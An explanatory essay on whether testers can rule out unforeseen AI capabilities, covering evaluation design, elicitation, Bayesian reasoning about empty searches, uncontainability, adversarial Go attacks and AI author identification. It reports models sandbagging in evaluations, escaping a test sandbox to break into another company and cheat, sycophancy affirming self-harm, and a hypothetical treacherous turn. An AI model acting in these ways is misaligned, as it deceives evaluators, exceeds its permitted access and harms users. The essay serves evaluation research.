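# Can human imagination rule out unanticipated AI capabilities?

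## What does it mean to rule out a capability?

A capability of an AI system is something it can do under some realistic set of instructions, tools and effort, whether or not it does so by default. Translating Portuguese is a capability, and so is breaking into a hospital's computer network. A few government institutes and the companies that build the most advanced systems test new systems for the capabilities that worry them most, such as mounting cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They often hope to show that a system cannot do the dangerous thing and is therefore safe to release.

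A tester has to think of a capability before testing for it. An unanticipated capability is one that nobody responsible for testing had named before someone observed it. People disagree about whether human imagination is good enough to make such capabilities unlikely, and about whether another method can make up for its gaps. Much of the disagreement depends on what "rule out" means.

### How a model comes by its abilities

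An accounting program can calculate depreciation because a programmer wrote a routine for it, and anyone with the source code could write a fairly complete list of what the program does. General-purpose AI models come with no such list because of how developers make them.

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes how developers build AI models. A model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound and have it make predictions. For language, it typically predicts the next word. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. In post-training, developers refine the model with worked examples and with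 reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They then add software around the model, called scaffolding, that lets it browse the web, run code or keep notes.

Developers don't write a model's abilities in one by one. A network that has picked up some chemistry can more easily predict the next word of a chemistry textbook, so training tends to produce networks that know some chemistry. Developers can aim for broad areas of ability, for example by training heavily on programming, but they find out what else the model has learned by trying it out. Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks. The skill came from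 training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

### One test, from threat to decision

A capability evaluation is a test, or set of tests, of what a system can do. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the design of one that Anthropic ran.

Ruling out a capability starts with a threat model, a description of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and using which capabilities. Here the harm is a biological attack, and the step being tested is acquisition, in which someone who does not know how to obtain a weapon learns how from a chatbot. No one can test that directly, so Anthropic used a proxy task, a safe and measurable substitute for the dangerous one. Participants, in groups of eight to ten, had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other participants also had Claude,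 Anthropic's model, with its safeguards removed so that refusals would not hide the information it could provide. Deloitte, the consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic measured uplift, the difference between the groups' scores. The control group provides what *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) calls the baseline.

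Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers this kind of trial along with expert probing, virology tasks and several other tests. On that evidence, the company could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 gave help at the level it labels ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), so it released the model under the stricter safeguards for that level. Under Anthropic's policy, being unable to rule out that level of help was enough reason to apply the safeguards, even without proof that the model was dangerous.

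Helping someone write a plan for a weapon can be very different from helping them make one. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a study in which non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also describes a trial in which 153 participants did laboratory work, and mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether they completed its several stages. The written task, a proxy for the physical work, made the models look more dangerous than the laboratory trial did. Proxy tasks can also understate the danger. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that these tasks may be too narrow, and that someone working outside the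 test's constraints may find approaches the evaluators never tried.

Risk assessments now determine whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its cyber skills, although the company's formal policy did not require it to (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies also increasingly rely on outside evaluators, who often get limited access and little time. Late in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders and for regulators to have the power to block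 releases (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

It is odd, then, that Casper and colleagues state flatly that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the question of how far, if at all, capability assessments can inform decisions about risk.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

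A safety case is the formal version of a company's assurance that it tested a system and found it safe. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough in a stated setting. An inability argument is a safety case that rests on the claim that the system lacks the capabilities needed to cause the harm in question.

Propensity, which is what a system tends to do with the abilities it has, is separate from capability. In April 2025 OpenAI's evaluations reportedly failed to detect how sycophantic GPT-4o had become, to the point of affirming some users' unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. This required no new skill, since any chatbot can agree with people. Propensity can also stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns that included unauthorised behaviour, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's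 latest AI model* reports. By contrast, a perfectly obedient model that helps a malicious user is dangerous because of its capabilities rather than its propensity.

Inability arguments are attractive because they do not depend on anyone's good conduct. A system that cannot design a pathogen will not design one for a terrorist, by mistake, or in pursuit of its own goals. A developer who can no longer argue inability has to argue from the system's tendencies or the safeguards around it, and those arguments have to hold even when people try to defeat them.

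A model's tendencies can affect measurements of its capabilities. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models performed worse during evaluations than in other contexts, a pattern researchers call sandbagging. A model that does this gets a score that understates its capability.

### Four cases

Suppose a system has a dangerous capability. That capability could relate to the testers' list in four ways, and in each case the claim that the system is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities fails.

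Testers may list a capability, test for it properly and find it, as happened with Mythos Preview's hacking. The UK government had tests ready, and AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* notes that the model could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. But after these tests, nobody could still claim that the model was safe because it was incapable of serious cyberattack.

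Evaluators may have listed a capability but failed to elicit it. Elicitation means getting a system to show its best performance, by prompting, tools or further training. When it is done poorly, low scores are weak evidence that a capability is missing. Barnett and Thiergart report that GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of the flaws of one type in a security benchmark, then 71% after other researchers gave it better scaffolding. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) makes the general point that a low benchmark score can reflect incidental failures instead of a real gap in ability.

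Testers may also set aside a capability that someone has already named because they think it implausible or far off. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues published a report listing things that most experts agreed AI could not then do, including carrying out multi-day projects independently and solving maths and science problems that call for novel insight. Such lists go out of date quickly. According to the same report, leading systems three years earlier could not reliably write working software from simple prompts. Yet a team short of time has little reason to build a test for something that experts call out of reach, so the capability can arrive and go unmeasured.

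Lastly, nobody may have named the capability. Only this is an unknown unknown in the strict sense, a capability that evaluators do not know they are failing to consider. Any example has to be historical or hypothetical, because naming a current one would take it out of the category. Barnett and Thiergart imagine a language model, also trained on genomic data, that spots biological threats humans have missed. Even this example gives only the general area, since they cannot say what the threats would be.

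The remedy depends on which case applies. Better elicitation would have fixed the GPT-4 Turbo result, but it does not help with a capability that no one has thought to elicit.

### The argument

The case against relying on foresight can be put in three lines:

1. Passing a set of capability evaluations is evidence only about the capabilities that evaluators named and tested for.
2. Evaluators cannot name every dangerous capability that an advanced general-purpose system might have.
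3. Therefore, passing the tests does not show that the system has no dangerous capability.

Premise 1 is specifically about passing, because tests sometimes reveal things that nobody set out to measure. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face, for information that helped them cheat. But a test run without surprises doesn't show that a model would score zero on all the tests that nobody wrote. A more serious objection to the premise is that results on named capabilities carry over to unnamed ones, for instance because one underlying level of ability governs both. If so, evaluators could learn about the unnamed capabilities without naming them.

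The argument depends mostly on Premise 2, which has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, no group of people could ever produce a complete list, because the system may find methods they cannot foresee. On the weak reading, nobody has shown that any actual list is complete. The weak reading is enough for the conclusion. Anyone who concludes that a system has no dangerous capability because it passed its tests is assuming that the listed capabilities and their tests leave out nothing that matters (the completeness assumption). That assumption needs support, and the way lists are made does not provide it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's rule, which admits a capability area only if someone can identify a causal pathway from it to severe harm, so the list omits any area for which nobody can imagine such a pathway.

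*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers the set of capabilities and behaviours that are relevant in some context but that evaluation has not adequately characterised. The paper calls this set a conceptual remainder, not a measurable inventory, and adds that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty without proving that a dangerous hidden capability exists. The remainder might contain nothing harmful. The argument is also compatible with a weaker claim, that passing many varied tests makes a hidden danger less likely. That may well be true, but it needs a separate defence, and it would not rule the danger out.

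### Three ways to rule something out

People do rule things out, with good reason, and some of the methods do not depend on imagination.

One way to rule out a capability is exhaustive search. A luggage lock with three dials has 1,000 settings. If someone tries them all and none opens it, no thief will open it by turning the dials. But a language model that reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>470</sup>, possible prompts of just 100 pieces. Testers can try only a sample of these, and long conversations, tools and further training all add to the possibilities.

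A known law can also forbid the outcome, however clever the agent. No AI system will build a perpetual-motion machine or write a program that shortens every file without losing information. There are 2<sup>n</sup> files of n bits and only 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 shorter ones, so at least two files would have to share a compressed version, and nobody could tell which to restore. Such a proof works without a list of the tricks a system might try, but the law must rule out the harm itself, and many laws rule out only one way of causing it. Mathematics may put a good cipher beyond any practical guessing attack, but an attacker who finds the password doesn't need to guess. KTVU reports that in a cybersecurity test Google disclosed in September 2026, its Gemini model broke into three companies, two of them with passwords and credentials from a public repository.

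The remaining way to rule out a capability is to show that a necessary ingredient is missing. A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, and CSIS observes that AI cannot give an ordinary user enriched uranium. This argument holds even against methods nobody has imagined, so long as the ingredient is necessary and stays out of reach. Either condition can fail. A state with scientists and a civilian nuclear industry already has much of what the ordinary user lacks, so an argument that is sound for one actor may fail for another. Knowledge is harder to withhold than material. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering the training data prevented models from acquiring knowledge about biological threats. But models can also pick up skills from material in their prompts (in-context learning), and Barnett and Thiergart warn that testers will find it hard to predict whether a system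 could fill its gaps that way. An argument from missing knowledge therefore has to cover what a model might read after release as well as what it learned in training.

"Nobody thought of it" is none of these. At most it means that the people on a testing team searched through their own ideas, which are not the same as the set of things the system can do and probably cover far less. It isn't based on a law or on anything the system lacks. It could still be some evidence if people had a good record of foreseeing what AI systems turned out to do, but the argument would then depend on that record, which someone would have to check.

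## Does it follow that an AI cannot do something because nobody can think how it would?

Engineers and locksmiths often infer that nobody can do something because they can't see how anyone would, and they are often right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, thinks this inference is unsafe for some agents (things that choose actions in pursuit of a goal). *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) defines an agent as uncontainable when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds, and so cannot predict sharply what it can and cannot do. Whether an agent is containable depends on who is imagining its strategies and on the domain in which it acts. Yudkowsky's examples, two board games and a household appliance, support rather different conclusions.

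### Tic-tac-toe, chess and the air conditioner

Two players can fill the nine squares of a tic-tac-toe board in at most 362,880 orders, and anyone who knows the basic strategy can always force a draw. Even a much smarter machine could only draw against them. So people can contain something smarter than themselves if the domain is small enough to search completely. Computers make it possible to search larger domains. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) gives the example of checkers, where no player can improve further once someone has fully worked out the best play.

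Deep Blue, an IBM program, beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict its every move could play as well as it did by making the predicted moves, so anyone who plays worse must fail to predict some of them. This argument is close to a proof, but it covers only exact moves. Yudkowsky notes that a beginner facing a chess program still knows it won't reach out and upset the board. The beginner can also be fairly sure of losing.

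*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, uses a thought experiment to distinguish predicting an agent's actions from predicting their results. An observer writes down, for each position, the probability of every move that the chess computer Deep Blue might make. A second player, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about each player's next move, yet expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to blunder. An observer can therefore know very little about an agent's methods and a good deal about its results, and the entry rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own.

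An evaluator who asks whether a system can get into a computer network by any means doesn't have to foresee how it would. But somebody still has to name network intrusion as the thing to look for, and no set of rules defines every possible catastrophe the way the rules of chess define a win.

Yudkowsky imagines people of the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They might well think of running cold river water over nearby surfaces. But if someone showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, they would not recognise it as a good solution, because they don't know how compressing and expanding a gas changes its temperature, or that electricity can drive a pump. Yudkowsky calls an agent strongly uncontainable when it knows facts that we don't and can use them to form strategies we could not recognise in advance as successful.

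A search for dangerous strategies can therefore fail because nobody thinks of the strategy, or because somebody thinks of it but dismisses it as silly. A longer brainstorming session does nothing to prevent the second failure, and may make it more likely if a tired team starts cutting the list down to what sounds plausible.

The air conditioner example shows how missing knowledge limits foresight, since the eleventh and twenty-first centuries differ in accumulated science, not in the quality of people's brains. It doesn't show that an AI system will have knowledge that people lack. The example is also limited because medieval householders could name the result they wanted, a cool house, even though they couldn't have thought of the method. Nobody in 1050 could have foreseen some other results, such as an attack that shuts down a power grid.

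To some extent, current AI systems already find things that people don't know, at least for a while. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), mentions AI runs that found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them. Other runs generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with formal proofs that a computer can check. Human overseers don't know about a newly found flaw until they read the output. But people can reproduce a flaw and check a formal proof, so these finds fall well short of strategies that we could not recognise as successful.

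### Rich domains

The real world is a rich domain, meaning that it is too large and irregular for us to search fully and its known rules do not set firm limits on what can be achieved in it. Tic-tac-toe meets neither condition. Chess, considered purely as a game, is too large to search fully, but its rules still set some firm limits. For example, no sequence of legal moves lets a lone king give checkmate. A chess match between two people in a hall is much richer, because a player could also distract the opponent, bribe the referee or swap a piece while nobody is looking, even though the rules prohibit all of these.

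Yudkowsky applies this even to tic-tac-toe. The guarantee of a draw assumes that the machine can only mark squares, but a real machine is a physical object in a world much more complicated than the game. He imagines one that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human player. The story is far-fetched, but it shows that the proof covers only moves within the game, not everything the machine could do.

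A testing environment can differ in the same way from the computers it runs on. When OpenAI's models left their isolated environment during the cybersecurity evaluation of July 2026, they used options outside the exercise the testers had set. A proof or a thorough search covers a model of the situation, and its conclusion holds for the real situation only if the model includes everything the agent can reach.

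### A weaker agent can still be a surprise

Yudkowsky points out that an agent can be less competent than a human overall and still be unpredictable, if it searches a part of a rich domain that humans handle badly. AIs could therefore find strategies people haven't imagined before they reach superintelligence, although much of the discussion of such strategies concerns superintelligence.

The board game Go provides a clean experimental case. The Go program KataGo plays far better than the best humans. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried to beat it using less than 14% of the computing power used to train it. Go programs normally learn by playing against themselves, but the researchers trained an opponent, called an adversary, against a fixed copy of KataGo, so it learned whatever worked against that one player. They also let the adversary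 use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from making that mistake and trained a second adversary. This one lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the ring because KataGo did not detect the threat in time. It won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Yet both adversaries lose to human amateurs.

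The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. This could not happen if strength at Go were a single ranking, since KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs. Wang and colleagues knew in advance that KataGo must have weak spots, because Go has roughly 10<sup>172</sup> possible states and nobody can compute perfect play, but they could not have said what the weak spots were. Blocking the first still left the second open to attack.

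The adversary beat a program, so the experiment is only an analogy for human evaluators and does not measure how they perform. Although the ring strategy was hard to find, human experts later understood it well enough to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

Barnett and Thiergart argue that a language model may have a profile of strengths and weaknesses that no human has, because it reads a far wider range of material than any person could and learns from it in a very different way. People often judge one another by assuming that certain abilities go together, so that someone who can't do long division probably can't design a bridge. If a model's abilities don't follow the human pattern, a tester who reasons this way will rule out capabilities the model has. Barnett and Thiergart add that a system that can learn new skills on its own no longer has a fixed profile. They base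 their argument on how developers train models and don't measure how unusual the profiles are. A measurement could show that models' abilities do cluster, perhaps in a pattern that testers could learn.

### How much is an empty search worth?

Failing to imagine how an AI would do something is still some evidence that it can't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how strong that evidence is.

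Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that the system has some route to a given harm. Let *s* be the probability that the search would find a route if one existed. Suppose the search finds nothing. That can happen because a route exists and the searchers missed it, which has probability *p*(1 − *s*), or because there is no route, which has probability 1 − *p*. The probability that a route exists, given that nobody found one, is the missed share of the total:

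*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*]

With even starting odds (*p* = 0.5), a failed search lowers the probability that a route exists to 9% if the searchers would have found an existing route nine times out of ten. If they would have found it one time in ten, the probability falls only to 47%, so they have learned almost nothing. The table gives the results for other starting probabilities.

| Chance that the search would find an existing route (*s*) | Remaining probability if *p* was 90% | If *p* was 50% | If *p* was 10% |
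|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% | 47% | 9% |
| 50% | 82% | 33% | 5% |
| 90% | 47% | 9% | 1% |
| 99% | 8% | 1% | 0.1% |

If nobody can think how an AI would do something, that is evidence that it can't. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely people were to find a route if one existed, and testers rarely know this. A team that has found nothing can count the hours it spent and the ideas it considered, but neither figure gives the chance that it would have found an existing route.

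Philosophers of physics have been arguing about the same kind of inference. Supporters of some theories that are hard to test directly point out that physicists have looked for rivals and found none. *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) sets out this "no alternatives argument" and its obvious weakness, that there may be alternatives nobody has conceived. *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (2017) treats the argument in Bayesian terms and shows that finding no alternatives raises both the probability that none exist and the probability that the searchers were not diligent or clever enough.

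Suppose AI testers think there is a 50% chance that a system has a route to doing some task (*p* = 0.5). They don't know whether they are good searchers, who would find an existing route 90% of the time (*s* = 0.9), or poor ones, who would find it 10% of the time (*s* = 0.1), and they think each equally likely. If they find nothing, the probability of a route drops from 50% to 33%, and the probability that they are poor searchers rises from 50% to 63%, because poor searchers find nothing more often. The testers should end up a little more reassured about the system and a little less confident in themselves, though in practice they are likely to notice only the reassurance.

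*No alternative to proliferation* (2017) also warns that physicists can eliminate rival theories by definition, if they accept as rivals only theories that meet all their existing requirements. Their conclusion that there are no rivals is then only as reliable as those requirements. The company rule that requires a causal pathway to severe harm carries the same risk. A half-formed worry doesn't meet the requirement, so the company records that it found nothing.

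Using a single value of *s* also hides the fact that searchers are much better at finding routes that resemble the ones they know. Suppose that, if a route exists, there is an 80% chance that it is of a familiar kind, which the team would catch 95% of the time, and a 20% chance that it is of an unfamiliar kind, which the team would catch 5% of the time. Starting again from *p* = 0.5, an empty search leaves a 19% probability that a route exists. If one does exist, there is now an 83% chance that it is of the unfamiliar kind. More searching of the same kind would help little, because even catching every familiar route would lower the overall probability only from 19% to 16%. A second team would also help less than it might seem if its members went to the same universities and read the same threat reports.

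Whether anything can raise the 5% depends on why it is low. David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, separates what we cannot yet imagine from what we could never imagine with any future science. More time, more varied experts or better tools might uncover a route of the first kind but not the second. Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, suspects that much of reality is permanently beyond us. One of his arguments is statistical. As far as anyone can tell, no other species has ever had the mental capacity to understand the world fully, and a simple rule for extrapolating from past cases makes it overwhelmingly likely that humans lack it too. Wolpert calls this argument crude. It treats humans as just another species, even though it uses human science as the standard for judging that the others fell short.

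The case against relying on imagination doesn't depend on Wolpert's stronger claim. A testing team has a few weeks before a release, so if a way for an AI to do something would take the team five years to imagine, they will miss it just as surely as one that humans could never imagine.

### Limits that hold for any agent

We can say something about *p* without listing an agent's options, because laws like the one that forbids perpetual motion lower *p* for every agent. Genewein and colleagues, who take the prospect of superintelligence seriously, say it is certain that AI progress far beyond the human level would not make a system omnipotent. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) observes that intelligent machines are physical devices, and supposing that they might escape the laws of physics means believing that nonphysical events can move physical things.

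The air conditioner, the best example on the other side, illustrates this too. A physicist who had never seen one could still calculate that an ideal machine pumping heat from a room at 22°C into a street at 37°C moves at most about 20 units of heat for each unit of work, whatever its design. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) argues more generally that a superintelligence would need an energy industry, and that its engines would obey the same limit on efficiency as ours. Inventions that push against the same laws may therefore look familiar rather than alien.

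Chemistry sets limits of the same kind. No mixture of reagents will turn lead into gold, because chemical reactions rearrange atoms without changing their nuclei. Nuclear reactions, however, can turn one element into another.

The medieval observer and others in the eleventh century also had firm views about what nature allows, and every later century has corrected some earlier views. But the corrections have mostly preserved what earlier scientists had measured well. Physicists replaced Newton's theory for very fast and very small things, but engineers still use it for bridges. New knowledge has mainly added possibilities in areas nobody had examined closely, which is where confident claims of impossibility are weakest.

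The more serious weakness of physical limits is that they are loose. A limit of twenty units of heat per unit of work is far more than anyone needs to cool a house. No law of physics forbids the harms that evaluators worry about most, because people or nature have already done them. Criminals break into hospital networks, con artists manipulate officials, and dangerous viruses evolve without a designer. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) holds that any thinking machine will run into fundamental limits, but he sees no reason to suppose that human intelligence is close to the limit, and little reason to suppose that the limit is far beyond it.

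#### Chaos

Chaos theory puts tighter limits on prediction. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so a tiny error in measuring the present ruins any forecast beyond a certain time. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* works through a simplified table with three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from its neighbours. Each time the ball bounces off a disk, the uncertainty about its path grows at least fivefold (twice the gap divided by the radius). If someone places the ball to within the width of an atom, about 10<sup>−10</sup> metres, then after 12 bounces the uncertainty is 5<sup>12</sup> times larger, or 2.4 cm. That is more than a disk's radius, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. More intelligence doesn't help, because quantum mechanics rules out placing the ball much more precisely than to an atom's width.

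In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson extend the point from pinball to weather and human behavior. Weather simulations become useless after about ten days. If human brains amplify small uncertainties in a similar way, even a superintelligence might be unable to predict how a particular person will react, which would make precise, long-term manipulation harder. They acknowledge that nobody knows how chaotic the brain is as a whole.

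Readers of the essay replied that an agent which can't predict a system can often still steer it. People can't forecast the weather a month ahead, but they build roofs. The pinball analysis itself includes an example: professional players keep the ball out of the chaotic part of the table by catching it on the flippers and aiming for ramps that bring it back. Another reader argued that people are already easily manipulated by others who are nowhere near superintelligent. Chaos rules out plans that depend on long forecasts of chaotic systems, but an agent can get around this by watching and correcting as it goes, or by picking a different plan.

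#### Complexity

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest tour through a set of cities. With every known method that is guaranteed to find it, the work can grow exponentially as cities are added. The writer Ramez Naam has argued that most interesting real-world problems scale badly in this way, so extra intelligence brings smaller and smaller gains.

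Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that complexity theorems usually concern exact answers to the worst cases by fully general methods, and an agent in the real world rarely needs any of those. For example, people have found the shortest route through one set of 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. An agent can also replace the problem with an easier one. A warehouse robot that sees poorly can work well once someone paints lines on the floor. By Gwern's account, the US National Security Agency gets encrypted data largely by bypassing the encryption, for instance by intercepting computers in the post, tapping private cables and obtaining keys through legal orders.

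A reader who discussed *Complexity no Bar to AI* on LessWrong thought it went too far, since computational complexity is still a decent guide to what is hard, especially for average cases and approximate answers. That seems right, and the two views are compatible. If a harm requires one exactly specified computation, and good evidence shows that even a rough answer to a typical case is infeasible to compute, *p* is low for every agent, but few harms depend on a computation that specific.

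### Does the argument prove too much?

In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar and philosopher John Danaher raises a different objection to appeals to powers beyond our imagination, comparing them to an argument in the philosophy of religion. Critics of religion point to suffering that seems pointless and infer that it probably is pointless, which a good and all-powerful God would not allow. Sceptical theists reject the inference, arguing that human minds are limited and God may have reasons we cannot grasp. But the same argument threatens to undermine ordinary moral reasoning. A sceptical theist who finds an injured child in the woods seems unable to say whether helping is right, since for all anyone knows the suffering serves some greater good.

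Danaher criticises Nick Bostrom's idea of a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well under testing and turns on people once it is strong enough. If we take that possibility as seriously as Bostrom asks, Danaher argues, good behaviour in tests never counts for much, and we should wonder whether a self-driving car is already waiting to turn on us. Readers can either treat this as a reductio and revise the original idea, or accept the consequence, in which case people should be far more worried than even Bostrom is and should stop AI research altogether. Danaher thinks this conflict shows how low a standard the debate has been using for what counts as possible.

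His paper is mostly about an AI's intentions, but the objection also applies to capabilities. Suppose someone says that failed tests and fruitless brainstorming show nothing, because the system may have powers we can't imagine. No result could then count against that claim, and it would apply equally well to a pocket calculator.

The objection succeeds against that version of the view. Someone who dismisses every empty search is in effect setting *s* to zero for all searches, and nothing supports that, since people do find routes by looking for them. If *s* is above zero, each empty search lowers the probability of a hidden route, even if only from 50% to 47%.

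The calculator shows why the more careful version avoids the problem. Its designers can explain everything it does, and it can't act on anything beyond its display, so *p* is tiny before anyone tries to imagine what else it might do. Yudkowsky's definition also allows for this, since a chess program can baffle a beginner on the board without doing anything mysterious off it. A general-purpose model that has internet access and can write code is different in ways anyone can inspect: its training is broader, it has more tools, and it works in a richer domain.

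Danaher's complaint about standards of possibility still counts against the common inference in this debate from "we can't exclude it" to "we should expect it". A low *s* barely changes the probability, so if *p* was small to begin with, it stays small.

The careful version can also be tested against evidence, despite the charge that nothing could count against it. For physical theories, *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* suggests checking how often earlier theories for which nobody could find a rival went on to predict correctly. For AI, the equivalent is to check how often people foresaw what systems turned out to do. A good record would be evidence that *s* is high, while a long run of surprises would be evidence that it is low.

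## How often have AI systems done things that nobody had foreseen?

The evidence on how well people have foreseen AI capabilities comes from individual cases and forecasting studies. In some individual cases, a system showed a capability that nobody seemed to be looking for. In forecasting studies, people put dates or probabilities on capabilities that someone had already named. The forecasts are much better data, but they don't measure the hardest part of foresight, which is thinking of the capability in the first place.

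It is hard to establish that nobody foresaw something an AI system did. Companies publish only part of what they test for, so an outsider can often show that testers had considered a capability but almost never that none of them had. People also say "nobody saw it coming" when a system did a familiar thing sooner or better than they expected, which is a different mistake from failing to imagine it at all.

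### Learning from examples and working in steps

Early language models usually needed further training for each new task. In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-3, then the company's largest model, could do a new task from a few solved examples in the prompt. Given some English words with their French translations, for example, it could translate another word without any change to its weights. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict the next piece of text.

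GPT-3's in-context learning surprised many outsiders, but its developers had already seen signs of it. A year earlier, OpenAI's researchers had found that GPT-2 could do a little translation and summarising when prompted in the right way, and they built GPT-3 partly to find out whether this would improve with size. So they knew about the ability before GPT-3 existed, but not how strong it would be.

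Outside developers had been using large language models since the middle of 2020, but step-by-step prompting took longer to find. In January 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large models solve many more problems if the examples in the prompt include the intermediate working. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM model solved about 57% of a set of grade-school word problems, up from about 18%. Later that year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with the words "Let's think step by step", which raised one OpenAI model's score on a set of arithmetic problems from 18% to 79%.

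Word problems were already a standard test, so people had already identified the capability, but testers had been asking in a way that hid it. This failure of elicitation was unusually wide. The same change in how testers asked also helped with arithmetic, common-sense questions and symbol puzzles, so many earlier scores turned out to be too low at once.

### Naming the author of a draft

The closest case to a capability that nobody had foreseen began with anecdotes. Some people who used the base version of GPT-4, before OpenAI turned it into a chat assistant, said that it identified them. In one story, the engineer Eric Drexler was drafting a piece with the model's help, and it kept producing text that named him as the author. Nobody knows how often the model named the wrong person, because people are less likely to repeat those stories.

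The journalist Kelsey Piper pastes unpublished drafts into each new AI model and asks who wrote them. The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* reports that Claude Opus 4.7, shortly after Anthropic released it in April 2026, named her from 125 words of a column about a foreign television series. It also identified her from a pupil's progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier, but needed about 500 words to recognize her from a fantasy novel. Piper had turned memory off, and a friend got the same answer on his own computer. The model failed to identify friends of hers who publish little, although for one of them it suggested two people from the same private chat group. Its explanations of how it reached its answers were often nonsense.

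Other writers tried the same thing. *Claude knows who you are* (2026) is by someone who claims to be among the most minor of internet writers, yet the model reliably identified them. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, Järviniemi got his own name about half the time from a short prompt, part of which he had translated from Finnish. But a reader of Piper's article suggested a less impressive explanation for her result: she is known for playing this game, so her name may be a good guess whenever someone asks a model to play it.

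Controlled tests have since ruled out luck or selective reporting as the whole explanation. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and simply asked who wrote it, without web access, writing samples or a list of candidates. One test used 15,000 anonymous reviews written for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so no model could have memorised them along with their authors' names. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right author for 55% of them. It also identified the username behind 69% of comments by very active users of the discussion site Reddit. Accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing had been in the training data and on how long the model reasoned.

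These figures don't show that style alone is enough to identify people, because a review of a paper on a narrow subject also narrows down who could have written it. *Truesight* proposes a benchmark that would help separate the two effects by testing whether a model is still accurate after the sentences are shuffled, names are hidden or another model paraphrases the text. The distinction matters little for privacy, because an anonymous reviewer can't avoid writing about the paper.

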